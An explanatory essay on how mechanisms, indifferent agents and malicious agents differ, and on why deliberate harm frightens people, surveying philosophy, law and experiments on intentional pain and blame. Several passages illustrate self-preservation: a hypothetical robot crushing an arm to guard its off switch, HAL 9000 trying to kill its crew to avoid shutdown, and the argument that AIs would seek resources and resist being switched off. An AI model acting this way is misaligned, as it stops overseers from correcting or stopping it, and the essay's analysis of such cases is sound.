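# Autonomy, Malice and the Fear of Machines

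## What separates a mechanism, an animal and an agent that chooses to harm

The fear of machines includes worries that an industrial robot will injure a worker, that a weapon will fire at the wrong target, and that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will stop obeying its owners. Two ideas recur in these worries, autonomy and malice. Autonomy roughly means that a machine acts without a person in charge of it, and malice is a wish to do harm. They are separate properties, though people often imagine them together in a machine that has escaped its controls and turned on its makers. A machine can injure someone without having either.

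How threatening a machine seems may not match how dangerous it is. Psychologists use experiments and surveys to study why people find machines threatening. The actual danger depends on the machine and its surroundings, and the evidence for it comes from accident records and tests of the machines. People could fear a harmless robot because its behaviour looks spiteful, but not a press that cuts off fingers every year.

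One injury, a crushed arm, can come about in at least five ways:

- (a) A factory press comes down while a worker's arm is under it.
- (b) A startled horse bolts and treads on the arm.
- (c) A robot carrying a load treats the arm as an obstacle and drives over it.
- (d) A robot crushes the arm to stop the person reaching its off switch.
- (e) A robot crushes the arm because it wants the person to suffer.

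A doctor looking at the X-ray might see no difference. The difference lies in what, if anything, the crushing was for.

### Mechanisms and agents

A mechanism, such as the press or a falling rock, causes harm by its workings alone, with no goal and no choice. An agent is a system that selects actions because of their expected results.

It can be hard to tell a mechanism from an agent by watching, since a mechanism may happen to suit some result perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, but in a wider pipe it would just sit there. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it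 would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate the idea with a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the odds are reversed, so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change goes left. A marble that had been rolling right would keep rolling right, and the press would keep stamping even if its stroke began to ruin the metal.

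Machines that somebody designed or trained are harder to classify. If a heater started to cool a room, its thermostat would not adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a reward). Once training ends and the system's behaviour no longer changes, they treat the whole training process as the agent. The three robots in the example are easier to classify, assuming each works out the consequences of its movements as it goes.

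Much of the time a horse is plainly an agent, since it learns where the feed is and changes its route when the feed moves, but a startle is closer to a reflex. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. drew the same line for people in *The Common Law* (1881), where he argued that a spasm is not an act because an act needs a willed contraction of the muscles. If the horse bolted purely by reflex, it was for that moment more like the press. If it was running from something, it had a goal, and the arm happened to be under its hooves.

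### Side effect, means and malice

Harm is a side effect when it follows from an action but plays no part in why the agent chose that action, as when a robot injures someone while moving a load across the floor. Harm is a means when the agent chooses it to serve a further aim, as when a robot harms someone to stay switched on. A robot acts from malice when it chooses harm for its own sake, because it wants the victim to suffer or be damaged.

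A simple test for telling these apart is whether the agent would still act this way if the harm no longer served some further aim. A robot that crushes a person's arm to protect its off switch has no reason to do so once it knows the switch has been disconnected, but a robot that wants suffering would crush the arm whether or not the switch worked.

The robot with the load would also carry on, because the injury never served its aim. A second change is needed to distinguish it from the malicious robot. If the arm were in a steel sleeve, the same movement would cause no injury or pain. The robot with the load would still drive on, but the malicious robot would no longer have a reason to move.

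| What crushes the arm | Same movement if it did no harm? | Same movement if the harm gained nothing further? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Yes | Yes | Mechanism |
| Startled horse | Yes | Yes | Reflex or side effect |
| Robot with a load | Yes | Yes | Side effect |
| Robot at the switch | No | No | Means |
| Robot that wants suffering | No | Yes | Malice |

Details can change which row a case belongs in. If the robot at the switch only needs to pin the arm but breaks it because its grip is too strong, pinning the arm is the means and breaking it is a side effect.

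Computer scientists have turned the idea into formal definitions of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) illustrate a similar test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would not want the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to collect the money and not to destroy the car. They also describe a coffee-fetching robot that gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. It intends all of these steps, because each helps it get the coffee.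 Under such definitions, harm as a means and malice are both intended harm, so the dead switch is still needed to tell them apart.

The agent's beliefs also matter, which is why the robot had to know about the switch. In another of their cases, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle to die and caused his death, but did not intend it when he hit him.

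Criminal courts use different distinctions. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, ranks them from most to least serious. The first is direct intent, where the person aims at the result. Next is oblique intent, where the person doesn't aim at the result but knows it is virtually certain, followed by recklessness and negligence. His example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. Even though the man has no wish to kill the passengers, English courts can still find the intent that murder requires. A human driver who did what the robot with the load did, knowing that the arm would break, could not avoid liability by pointing out that the injury was a side effect.

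The word "malice" also has a looser meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Holmes, in *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, a later lecture in the same book, took the everyday sense to be harm desired "for its own sake as an end in itself", and argued that criminal law requires much less. He discusses a prisoner who set fire to his prison solely to escape. Some lawyers had thought that such a burning was not malicious, but Holmes reported that the better opinion was that it was arson, since an intentional burning was enough. By the plain test the fire was a means, because the prisoner would have had no reason to light it if the door had been open.

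*The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2025) traces the philosophical history of the everyday sense of malice in the work of the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Schopenhauer held that an egoist will hurt others when it brings an advantage, whereas a malicious person hurts them even to his own disadvantage. Hassan argues that malice is not just another form of self-interest, even if cruel people enjoy their cruelty. Following Joseph Butler's criticism of psychological egoism, Hassan reasons that nobody could take pleasure in another's pain without already caring about that pain, so the pleasure is a by-product of the aim. If a robot's builder gave it the goal "make this person suffer", its choices would fit the pattern of malice whether or not it felt anything. Some readers will fairly object to saying that such a robot "wants" suffering, but we can test its behaviour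 without settling that question.

Schopenhauer also thought that no animal tortures just for the sake of torturing. Hassan doubts this, citing cats, and suggests that it is more plausible as a claim about degree. Either way, the startled horse is unlikely to be acting from malice.

An agent is indifferent when it gives no weight to the harm its actions do. The robot with the load is indifferent if it gives the arm no weight when it picks a route. A robot that brakes and swerves but still hits the arm has done harm as side effect without being indifferent. So has the robotic surgeon that Ward and colleagues imagine, which operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. An agent can also be indifferent while doing harm as means. The robot at the switch uses the injury and may give it no weight. A malicious agent cannot be indifferent, because it gives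 the victim's suffering a great deal of weight and treats it as a reason to act.

### Three senses of autonomy

When engineers call a robot autonomous, they often mean only that nobody is steering it. This is autonomy in its weakest sense, unattended operation, and it also describes a press running on an automatic cycle.

A machine is autonomous in a stronger sense when a person gives it a goal and it chooses the means of reaching it. *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* (Burri, 2016) draws on a robotics contest that DARPA, a US military research agency, held in California in June 2015. The operators of one entrant, a robot called CHIMP, gave it general instructions, and the robot planned and carried out its own limb movements and grasps. Burri cites Curtis Karnow, a writer on tort law, who finds robots interesting when people set their goals but cannot predict how the robots will reach them.

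A machine is autonomous in the strongest sense if it sets or changes its own aims and can refuse commands. In *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) arrange tools on a six-step scale. At the bottom is the hand axe, for which a human body supplies the energy, the movement and the purpose, and at the top is a hypothetical machine with total autonomy. One step below the top are robots that set some of their own aims under human monitoring, such as a household robot that notices its user keeps forgetting his door key and starts playing memory games with him. They also warn against confusing the engineering and philosophical senses of "autonomy", since a robot that solves problems unaided does not thereby have the freedom that the word implies for a person.

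None of the robots in the example needs to choose its own goals. The robot with the load only has to pick its route. The robot at the switch may be protecting the switch so that it can finish a job a person gave it. Even the malicious robot may have got its cruel goal from its builder.

Harm done through a machine can be malicious even if the machine has no autonomy. Someone with a grudge could sit at a console and steer a robot, joint by joint, onto a victim's arm. The malice would be the operator's, and the robot would be a tool, as a hammer would be. Ashton describes the law in similar terms, saying that a person who intends an algorithm to commit a crime, and succeeds, is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool. The victim, who can see only the robot, may not know that a person is controlling it.

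### Fear, perceived threat, blame and danger

Studies of people's reactions to machines measure different things, and a result about one need not hold for another. Fear is an emotion, which researchers usually record by asking people how afraid they feel. Perceived threat is a judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists divide it into realistic threat, which concerns safety, jobs and resources, and identity threat, which concerns whatever people think makes humans distinct. A robot that paints well might score high on identity threat without anyone worrying that it will injure them.

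Blame is a judgement about who deserves to answer for a harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose calculating it without considering intention. They compare how likely the harm was, given the act, with how likely it would have been under an alternative, and reduce the result if the alternative was costly. If driving over someone's arm carries a 90 per cent chance of injury and a free detour carries a 10 per cent chance, the degree of blame is 0.8. It would be lower if the detour were expensive. On this account, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one bears full blame for the one death, even though he did not intend it.

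Actual human reactions are less orderly, and it seems people can be angry at a thing without believing it chose to do harm. Holmes remarked that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked", and argued that early law grew out of vengeance for deliberate wrongs. Yet he also observed that a civilised man will kick a door that pinches his finger. In Exodus, an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned, and the Athenians expelled from their territory stones and pieces of steel that had killed a man.

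A machine's danger is how likely it is to do harm and how bad that harm would be. It depends on force, speed, access and safeguards as well as goals. A malicious robot with the motors of a toy is less dangerous than an industrial press.

In psychology, mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to a thing. Researchers usually split it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Both are the observer's judgments and can be wrong. People may attribute agency to a machine that is a pure mechanism, or fail to notice it in a real agent.

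Effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual answers. If one group rates a robot's threat at an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, another rates a second robot at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.25, then *d* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.8 the groups overlap considerably. If the answers are bell-shaped, a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 71 per cent of the time. Because *d* measures only the difference in ratings, the two robots may be equally harmless.

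## Arguments about why deliberate harm should frighten more

A spiteful robot may not deserve more fear than a press that does the same damage to an arm. People who fear the robot more may be confusing fear with anger. Or they may be right, because the victim of deliberate harm can infer something about what will happen next.

### Resentment, fear and horror

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a well-known account of why other people's intentions matter to us. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) is mainly about whether blame would still make sense if earlier causes fixed everything people do, but it starts from small personal injuries. Someone might tread on your hand by accident while trying to help you, in contemptuous disregard of your existence, or because he wants to injure you. Strawson assumed that the accident might hurt just as much, which psychologists have since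 tested. But you would normally feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt or malice that you would not feel at the accident.

Even resentment doesn't require malice. Strawson thinks you will resent a man who treads on your hand because you don't matter to him, as well as one who wants to hurt you.

Strawson next considers what people say to excuse an injury. Some excuses, such as "He was pushed" and "He didn't realise", make it inappropriate to resent this injury, but we still treat the man as a normal adult. Others, such as "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour", change how we see the person himself. We move towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson writes that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". This attitude can include fear, repulsion and pity,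 but not resentment or anger.

So the trodden hand explains anger much better than it explains fear. Fear can survive when resentment is out of place, and one can even rise as the other falls. Suppose the man has a compulsion to stamp on hands. Learning this should reduce your resentment but give you a strong reason to keep your hands away from him. Or suppose a woman finds old letters showing that a colleague, now dead, damaged her career out of spite. She may resent him bitterly, but she has nothing to fear from him.

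Intentions can still matter to fear indirectly, because they help you predict whether the cause of an injury will persist. A man who trod on your hand because a crowd pushed him is unlikely to do it again once the crowd has gone. A man who wanted to hurt you may come back, and a contemptuous man will probably tread on your hand whenever it is in his way. Ill will is therefore one sign of danger among others, such as force and access.

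*The Nature of Horror* (Carroll, 1987) defines the emotion that horror stories aim to produce. By this definition, Dracula horrifies a reader when the thought of him causes physical agitation, such as a shudder, and the reader judges him both threatening and impure. A monster that was only threatening would arouse fear, and one that was only impure would arouse disgust.

Carroll took his idea of impurity from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who linked it to things that do not fit a culture's categories. Zombies, for example, are both living and dead, and werewolves are part human and part wolf. Carroll lists robots beside haunted houses and the murderous car in Stephen King's *Christine* because all of them mix the animate and the inanimate. A robot could therefore seem impure just by moving as if it were alive, whatever it was trying to do.

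Carroll's definition doesn't require malice. The closest he comes is a remark that the threat may be moral as well as physical. A later restatement of the theory, IAI News' *The Philosophy of Horror*, describes horrific monsters as hostile to humans, but it also counts swarms of killer bees, which are hard to describe as malicious. Bátori, in *Genre Identification and the Case of Horror*, objects that events, not just monsters, can be threatening and impure. If he is right, horror doesn't need a creature, malicious or not.

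Carroll also noticed that many monsters look too weak to be frightening. A coordinated six-year-old could probably escape a tottering zombie or a severed hand, yet audiences accept them as unstoppable. He suggests this is because cultures tend to credit impure things with magical powers. Something similar might make a humanlike robot with feeble motors seem more dangerous than it is. This is a guess, because Carroll's examples come from stories and he said he had checked his theory only casually.

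### Predicting an opponent

A better reason to fear deliberate harm comes from how we predict what things will do. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) asks how a person playing chess against a computer could work out its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the effects of each input through its circuits, or take the design stance and study its program, assuming that it will run as designed. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the computer's goals and information, and expecting the computer to make it.

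Dennett recommends the intentional stance when we have reason to think that a thing is well designed for its goals and we have no other practical way to predict what it will do. We use it on animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about its brain. The method fails when the design is poor, since a faulty program may make a stupid move that no rational analysis would predict.

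Taking the intentional stance toward a chess computer does not require believing that it is conscious or belongs to the moral community. Dennett treats the choice as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. She can also refuse to treat it as an agent and "accept its checkmates". Dennett's definition differs from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent because it depends on an observer. A thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it.

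Unlike predicting bad weather, predicting the chess computer requires the player to consider his own weaknesses. Dennett imagines a player who cannot see four moves ahead and is too fond of exchanging knights and bishops. The player has to consider whether the computer has this information about him. If it does, it may set a trap five moves deep without wishing him any harm.

### The unguarded door

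If a house has ten doors and guards at nine of them, a storm that strikes one door at random will hit the unguarded one 1 time in 10. An adversary who can look at the doors before choosing will pick the unguarded one every time, so the guards give no protection against that adversary.

The difference also affects how much a partial defence is worth. If three doors have no guard, a storm has a 30 per cent chance of hitting an unguarded door, and posting one more guard cuts that to 20 per cent. The extra guard achieves nothing against the adversary, who gets in every time until all the doors are guarded.

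Risk analysts drew a similar distinction after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) point out that analysts had successfully used probabilities to study natural hazards and engineering failures, but that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) therefore makes the probability of damage from an attack depend on both the attacker's effort and the defender's investment. Defenders who publish an analysis of their own weaknesses may also help an attacker, though they do not make a storm more likely.

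Although these papers are about enemies, enmity is not what makes the difference. The rows below show this by varying the visitor's motive independently of his ability to look. In each row, the visitor tries one door.

| Who or what comes to the house | Can it see the guards? | Chance of reaching the unguarded door |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | No | 1 in 10 |
| Burglar who hates the owner, in the dark | No | 1 in 10 |
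| Burglar who hates the owner, in daylight | Yes | Certain |
| Robot that must fetch a parcel from the hall | Yes | Certain |
| Robot that must fetch a parcel from the garden | Yes | None |

A burglar is more dangerous than a storm because he can search for a way to reach his goal, and this search doesn't require malice. In the dark, he can't look for an open door, so his hatred of the owner gives him no advantage over the storm. A robot sent to the hall has nothing against the owner, but it does as well as the burglar does in daylight if it can look around and the open door serves its goal.

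A malicious agent always has a reason to look for its victim's weak points, whereas an agent with another goal has one only if those weak points are useful to it. A robot collecting a parcel from the garden ignores the open door of the house, and a robot sent to the hall has no reason to stay once it has the parcel. A burglar who hates the owner is interested in any weakness that would let him hurt her, and if he gets in he will look for the next one. Writers disagree about how often a capable AI would find such weaknesses useful, and some argue that machines with very different goals would still have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

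### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again, while an accident, such as a rock falling down a hill, is often over once it has happened.

Suppose the guards at the ten doors are now hidden, so nobody can tell in advance which door is open. A storm that strikes at random may hit the same guarded door several times. It takes ten strikes on average to hit the open one, and the chance of hitting it within ten strikes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An intruder who remembers which doors have failed needs 5.5 attempts on average and ten at most. Memory alone therefore nearly halves the expected number of attempts, and an intruder who also learns from his failures where the guards tend to stand will need even fewer.

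But many accidents do repeat. A press may come down thousands of times a day, more often than any enemy attacks, and a river can flood every spring. Attackers also stop, as a thief does once he has what he wants. Whether harm will recur depends on whether its cause is still there, and both ill will and a missing safety guard can persist for years.

A stronger version of the argument is that an attacker who intends harm may find a way around the victim's precautions. If an engineer fits a guard to the press, the guard should keep working because the press won't adapt to it. But a burglar who finds the door locked may try a window. The IAI News article on horror mentions the film *Jaws: The Revenge*, in which a shark pursues a family to the Bahamas for revenge. That family can't rely on getting out of the water, as ordinary swimmers can.

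Precautions against a mechanism can add up to lasting safety, but guarding against an agent that looks for ways around each precaution may take constant attention. This is also true of agents without malice, such as a robot that has to reach the hall and will try the window if the door is locked.

### Whether indifference is worse

Malice might be less frightening than a blind hazard in one respect, because a malicious agent can respond to what its victim does and so, unlike a falling rock, can be deterred. Suppose an attacker values hurting someone at 10 points and would lose 30 points if caught. If he thinks the chance of being caught is above one in three, the attack is not worth it to him, so a visible camera might deter him. Strawson allows that we can negotiate even with someone towards whom our attitude is wholly objective, although we cannot reason with him.

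Responding to incentives is an advantage of agents over mechanisms, however, and an indifferent agent can do it too. Suppose the robot with the load drives over an arm because this saves five seconds. If its designer makes it count each injury as a ten-second delay, it will go around the arm. It gains nothing from the injury itself, so a small penalty is enough. The malicious robot might accept an hour's delay for the chance to hurt someone. For the same reason, Schopenhauer's malicious person would be harder to deter than his egoist.

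Appeasement works best when harm is a means to something else. A robber who threatens someone for her wallet may leave once he has it. If an agent wants only her suffering, she has nothing else to offer it. Real enemies usually also want other things, such as money or an apology, which makes a bargain possible.

One reason indifference might be worse than hatred is that the person in danger may have no influence over an indifferent agent. The robot's designer can change the penalty for running over an arm, but the owner of the arm can't. An enemy's plans would at least involve her. He might want her alive, or want her to admit that he was right, and she could refuse to cooperate. The robot with the load needs nothing from her, so she has nothing to withhold.

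Another reason is scale, since malice usually has a target, while side effects can harm anyone nearby. A malicious robot that pursues one person and has a 90 per cent chance of injuring her causes 0.9 injuries on average. A project that exposes 1,000 people to a 1 per cent chance of injury causes an average of 10. An agent that gives no weight to harm would not stop the project because of 10 expected injuries, or even 10,000.

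If the project exposed only 50 people, it would cause 0.5 injuries on average, fewer than the malicious robot. People who see a side effect coming can also move out of its way, whereas the malicious robot would follow them. Malice is worse when the victim could otherwise escape, but indifference is the greater danger when the agent is powerful, its work affects many people who cannot get away, and nobody can change its priorities.

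### Control without steering

Even if it matters a great deal whether someone can correct a machine, autonomy may not be frightening in itself. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) argues that the lack of direct and conscious control over an autonomous machine is not, in principle, a reason to fear it. The paper opens with the example of HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL begins as an ideal colleague, but when it malfunctions and the crew decide to deactivate it, it tries to kill them so that it can continue the mission in its own way.

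Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio start with human skill. A good tennis player no longer watches her racket, and most of us type our PIN without thinking about the digits. We stop paying attention because we have become better at the task. They infer that control is a capacity, distinct from the activity of controlling. A security guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers come in from underneath is engaged in controlling but does not have control.

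They apply the same distinction to machines. When a university department installs automatic lights, its members stop flipping switches, but they may have more control over their energy use than before, because the system reliably turns the lights off. The members need overall control, which they have here if they take part in a decision process that can reverse the change, such as a department meeting. They may not need an off switch. If administrators imposed the lights and the department had no say, its members would lack control even if they liked the result.

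The paper accepts that military drones may need more than this. A political leader who approved autonomous drones might be responsible for what they do, but she could hardly claim to still control them without a shut-down button.

The lights are also an easy case because they do nothing to stop the department from changing its mind. HAL and the robot that protects its off switch both act to prevent that. A vote to remove a machine gives people no control if the machine can block the removal or do its damage before they meet. The argument refutes the idea that unattended operation is frightening in itself, and it extends to a machine that chooses its own means, as long as people can still stop it in time.

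Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think direct conscious control is preferable to delegation when we have reason to believe that the routines guiding our automatic behaviour may conflict with our general goals, or that someone else may take control of that behaviour and turn it against us. They cautiously extend both conditions to robots. A delivery robot whose route planner gives no weight to people's arms meets the first condition, since its owner presumably wants the parcel delivered without injuries. If a stranger with a grudge could take over the robot, the owner would also have to worry about malice.

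## Experiments on deliberate, accidental and natural harm

People have a practical reason to fear a deliberate attacker more than an accident that did the same damage, because the attacker may come back or look for a weak point. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that remove this reason by keeping the harm the same and changing only its source. Most of these experiments measured pain, blame, estimates of damage or choices between risks, rather than fear itself.

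### Electric shocks from a stranger

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) tested whether an electric shock hurts more when somebody has chosen it. They recruited 48 people but dropped four who suspected a trick and one who didn't follow the instructions, leaving 43 for the analysis. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and then went to a separate room. The experimenters set the voltage for each person to be "very uncomfortable", and each shock went to the wrist and lasted a thousandth of a second. Participants rated each shock on a seven-point scale from not at all uncomfortable to extremely uncomfortable.

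The experiment began with two practice rounds in which a computer gave the shocks. The screen then offered two tasks, rating a shock or comparing the pitch of two tones, and the participant believed that a partner next door would choose between them. In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but the participant still received the shock because, as the experimenters had explained, the computer was swapping the choices without the partner's knowledge. Participants in both conditions saw the partner's choice and the coming task in advance, so they expected the shock.

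The two groups gave similar ratings in the practice rounds. In the three rounds that followed, ratings averaged 3.62 for intended shocks and 3.00 for unintended ones. The reported figures imply an effect size *d* of about 0.7, which is close to large, but with only 43 people the true effect could be very small or much larger. People usually get used to a repeated pain, and ratings in the unintentional group fell steadily, but ratings in the intentional group did not. Gray and Wegner concluded that malice keeps people from getting used to a pain.

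"Malice" may be too strong a word for what the participants saw. In a pilot test, people rated the chosen shocks as clearly intentional (5.64 out of 7, against 2.17 for the others), but rated the partner's blameworthiness at only 2.43 out of 5. The partner who gave unintentional shocks had also apparently tried to spare the participant a shock. The experiment therefore compared an unkind choice with a kind one that went wrong, and the difference between the groups could have arisen because the partner's apparent kindness soothed one of them.

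Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) separated the two possibilities in *Social redistribution of pain and money*. One player decided in advance how to split 24 shocks between himself and a receiver, and on other trials the computer picked the split at random. The 25 receivers with complete data rated the intensity of the shocks on a ten-point scale. A generous split, in which the receiver got 6 shocks and the other player took 18, hurt less if the other player had chosen it, with ratings about 0.65 points lower than when the computer had picked the same split. For a selfish split, in which the receiver got 18 shocks and the other player took 6, it made almost no difference whether the player or the computer had chosen it (0.05 points).

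This is only a partial failure to reproduce Gray and Wegner's result. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 34 people to have a good chance of detecting a medium effect. They also suggest that ratings level off after many shocks, which would leave little room for selfishness to raise them. And the selfish player wanted to spare himself, so the receiver's pain was a side effect, whereas Gray and Wegner's partner had nothing obvious to gain from choosing the shock. Perhaps a shock hurts more when it is given out of spite but not when it is given out of selfishness.

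A third experiment comes closer to measuring perceived threat, because participants reported what they had expected to happen to them. Undeger, Visser and colleagues (2021) recruited 31 people and analysed brain scans from 26 of them for *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning*. Each participant watched two partners say whether they would like to deliver shocks. One said yes and the other said no. Both partners then made a series of choices between pairs of images, and each caused the same number of shocks. The participant knew that the partner who had said no was unaware of causing any.

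Participants rated the willing partner's shocks as more uncomfortable (*d* = 0.62). They were also angrier with that partner (*d* = 0.65) and wanted to give more shocks back (*d* = 0.68). Afterwards, they said they had expected more shocks from the willing partner and had received more. Both beliefs were wrong in this experiment, though outside the laboratory it is sensible to expect more harm from somebody who has volunteered to hurt you.

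Some of these results are shaky. Five participants doubted for more than half the time that the set-up was real. When Undeger and colleagues took doubt into account, the differences in discomfort and in the remembered number of shocks were no longer statistically significant, though the differences in expectation, anger and revenge were still significant. The researchers also measured people's pupils, expecting them to widen at images that signalled a shock. They responded no more to those images than to the safe ones, so this measure could not show whether people were more alarmed by the willing partner. An earlier experiment by the same group had found brain activity patterns specific to intended threats, but this one did not. Overall, the experiment gives stronger evidence that intention makes people angry than that it adds to their pain.

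### Adding up the damage

People also seem to think that deliberate harm does more damage. In the first of several studies in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013), participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. One group read that he had made a mistake, and the other that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, although the sum was the same. The executive in the second version wasn't malicious in the strict sense, because he used the harm as a means of making his employees work harder.

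The people in the second group may have been right, because a worker whose boss has cheated him has lost pay and also has to go on working for that boss. The later studies avoided this problem by asking a question with a correct answer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a town with a severe water shortage and watched a series of costs appear quickly on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. They then estimated the total. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the right figure, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water overestimated it by about $2,200.

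Paying people for accuracy did not remove the error. Giving them a separate space to write how much the culprit should pay as punishment did not remove it either, though this should have let them express their disapproval without inflating the sum.

A drought has no culprit, however, so this comparison changes both whether a person caused the shortage and whether it was intended. People might also overestimate the cost of a shortage that a careless engineer had caused. The study of the chief executive is better evidence about intention, because the same man caused the loss in both versions.

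Ames and Fiske think that people exaggerate the damage because they want to build a case against whoever did it. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they tried to measure this desire more directly, with methods borrowed from research on animals. If they are right, the exaggeration comes from something closer to Strawson's resentment than to fear.

Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from judging intentional harms as worse than equivalent accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, more than 160 participants in all, who rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, even though the accidental cases covered an equivalent range of harms. Judges and attorneys rated accidental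 harms lower than the untrained group did and intentional harms about the same, so the gap was, if anything, wider among the experts.

Moral judgements follow a similar pattern. People consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm, which Cushman (2015) describes in a review as one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. People also distinguish between kinds of knowing harm. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications, whose plans were published before data collection. In these, 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online judged an action more moral if it caused harm as a by-product than if it caused the harm directly. The effect size was about 0.46 in each sample, smaller than in the original 2002 experiment. The participants were judging right and wrong, and someone could give the same answers without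 fearing either action.

### Disasters with and without a culprit

People judge harm caused by humans more harshly than the same harm caused by nature, even when it isn't deliberate. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people evaluated the same bad outcome with different causes. Siegrist's (2018) lecture slides include the wording of one pair of stories. In the first, a large amount of oil leaks into the sea from an oil platform. In the second, the oil seeps naturally through cracks in the sea floor. More than 1,200 birds die in both, and people judged the outcome more negatively when humans had caused it.

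Nobody in either story wants to kill birds. A reader would probably see the leak from the platform as an accident, perhaps a preventable one. So malice can't explain the difference, although blame for carelessness might. Fear for one's own safety probably doesn't explain it either, since an oil spill at sea doesn't endanger most people who read about it.

Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and people still evaluated nuclear power more negatively, although neither technology intends harm. They attribute this to affect, the good or bad feeling a person already has about a hazard, which influences how that person interprets new information. If people have similar feelings about robots, the same accident statistics might look worse for a robot than for a lift.

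Real disasters are harder to compare because the harm is rarely the same. CARISMAND's *The impact and consequences of man-made disasters as compared to natural hazards* (2018), a summary from a European project on culture and disasters, reports that human-made disasters affect more people, worry them more and cause more suffering afterwards, especially from chronic stress. But residents may wonder for years whether a chemical leak has made them ill, whereas floodwater recedes. Some of the extra stress could therefore come from the type of damage rather than from its human cause.

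Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, compared with problems such as malnutrition, because the intent makes the harm seem larger. Their experiments make this plausible, but they tested estimates of damage already done, not the fear of another attack. That fear also complicates comparisons between terrorism and accidents.

Suppose a bomb and a gas explosion each kill ten people. If the bombers are still free and have a 20 per cent chance of killing ten more, the expected number of further deaths is two. After the gas explosion, that number may be close to zero once engineers have replaced the pipe, so people have good reason to be more afraid after the bomb. To test whether intention itself frightens people, an experimenter would have to match the risk of further deaths as well as the number already killed.

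### Worse odds to avoid betrayal

Economists have matched the chances explicitly in games played for real money. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) compared people's willingness to trust a stranger with their willingness to take a bet. The player can keep $10 or hand it over. According to Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), handing it over gives the stranger $30, which he can either share equally or divide by keeping $22 and returning $8. The player states the lowest probability of an equal split at which she would hand over the money. In another version, both people face the same possible payoffs as before, but chance determines the split instead of the stranger.

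If she cares only about her average winnings, she should take the risk in either version when 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is more than 10, or when *p* is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent). But people demanded better odds from a stranger than from chance. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, players generally asked for 30 to 40 per cent when chance decided, and the gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. A player who would accept a 35 per cent chance from a lottery might therefore want 50 per cent from a person.

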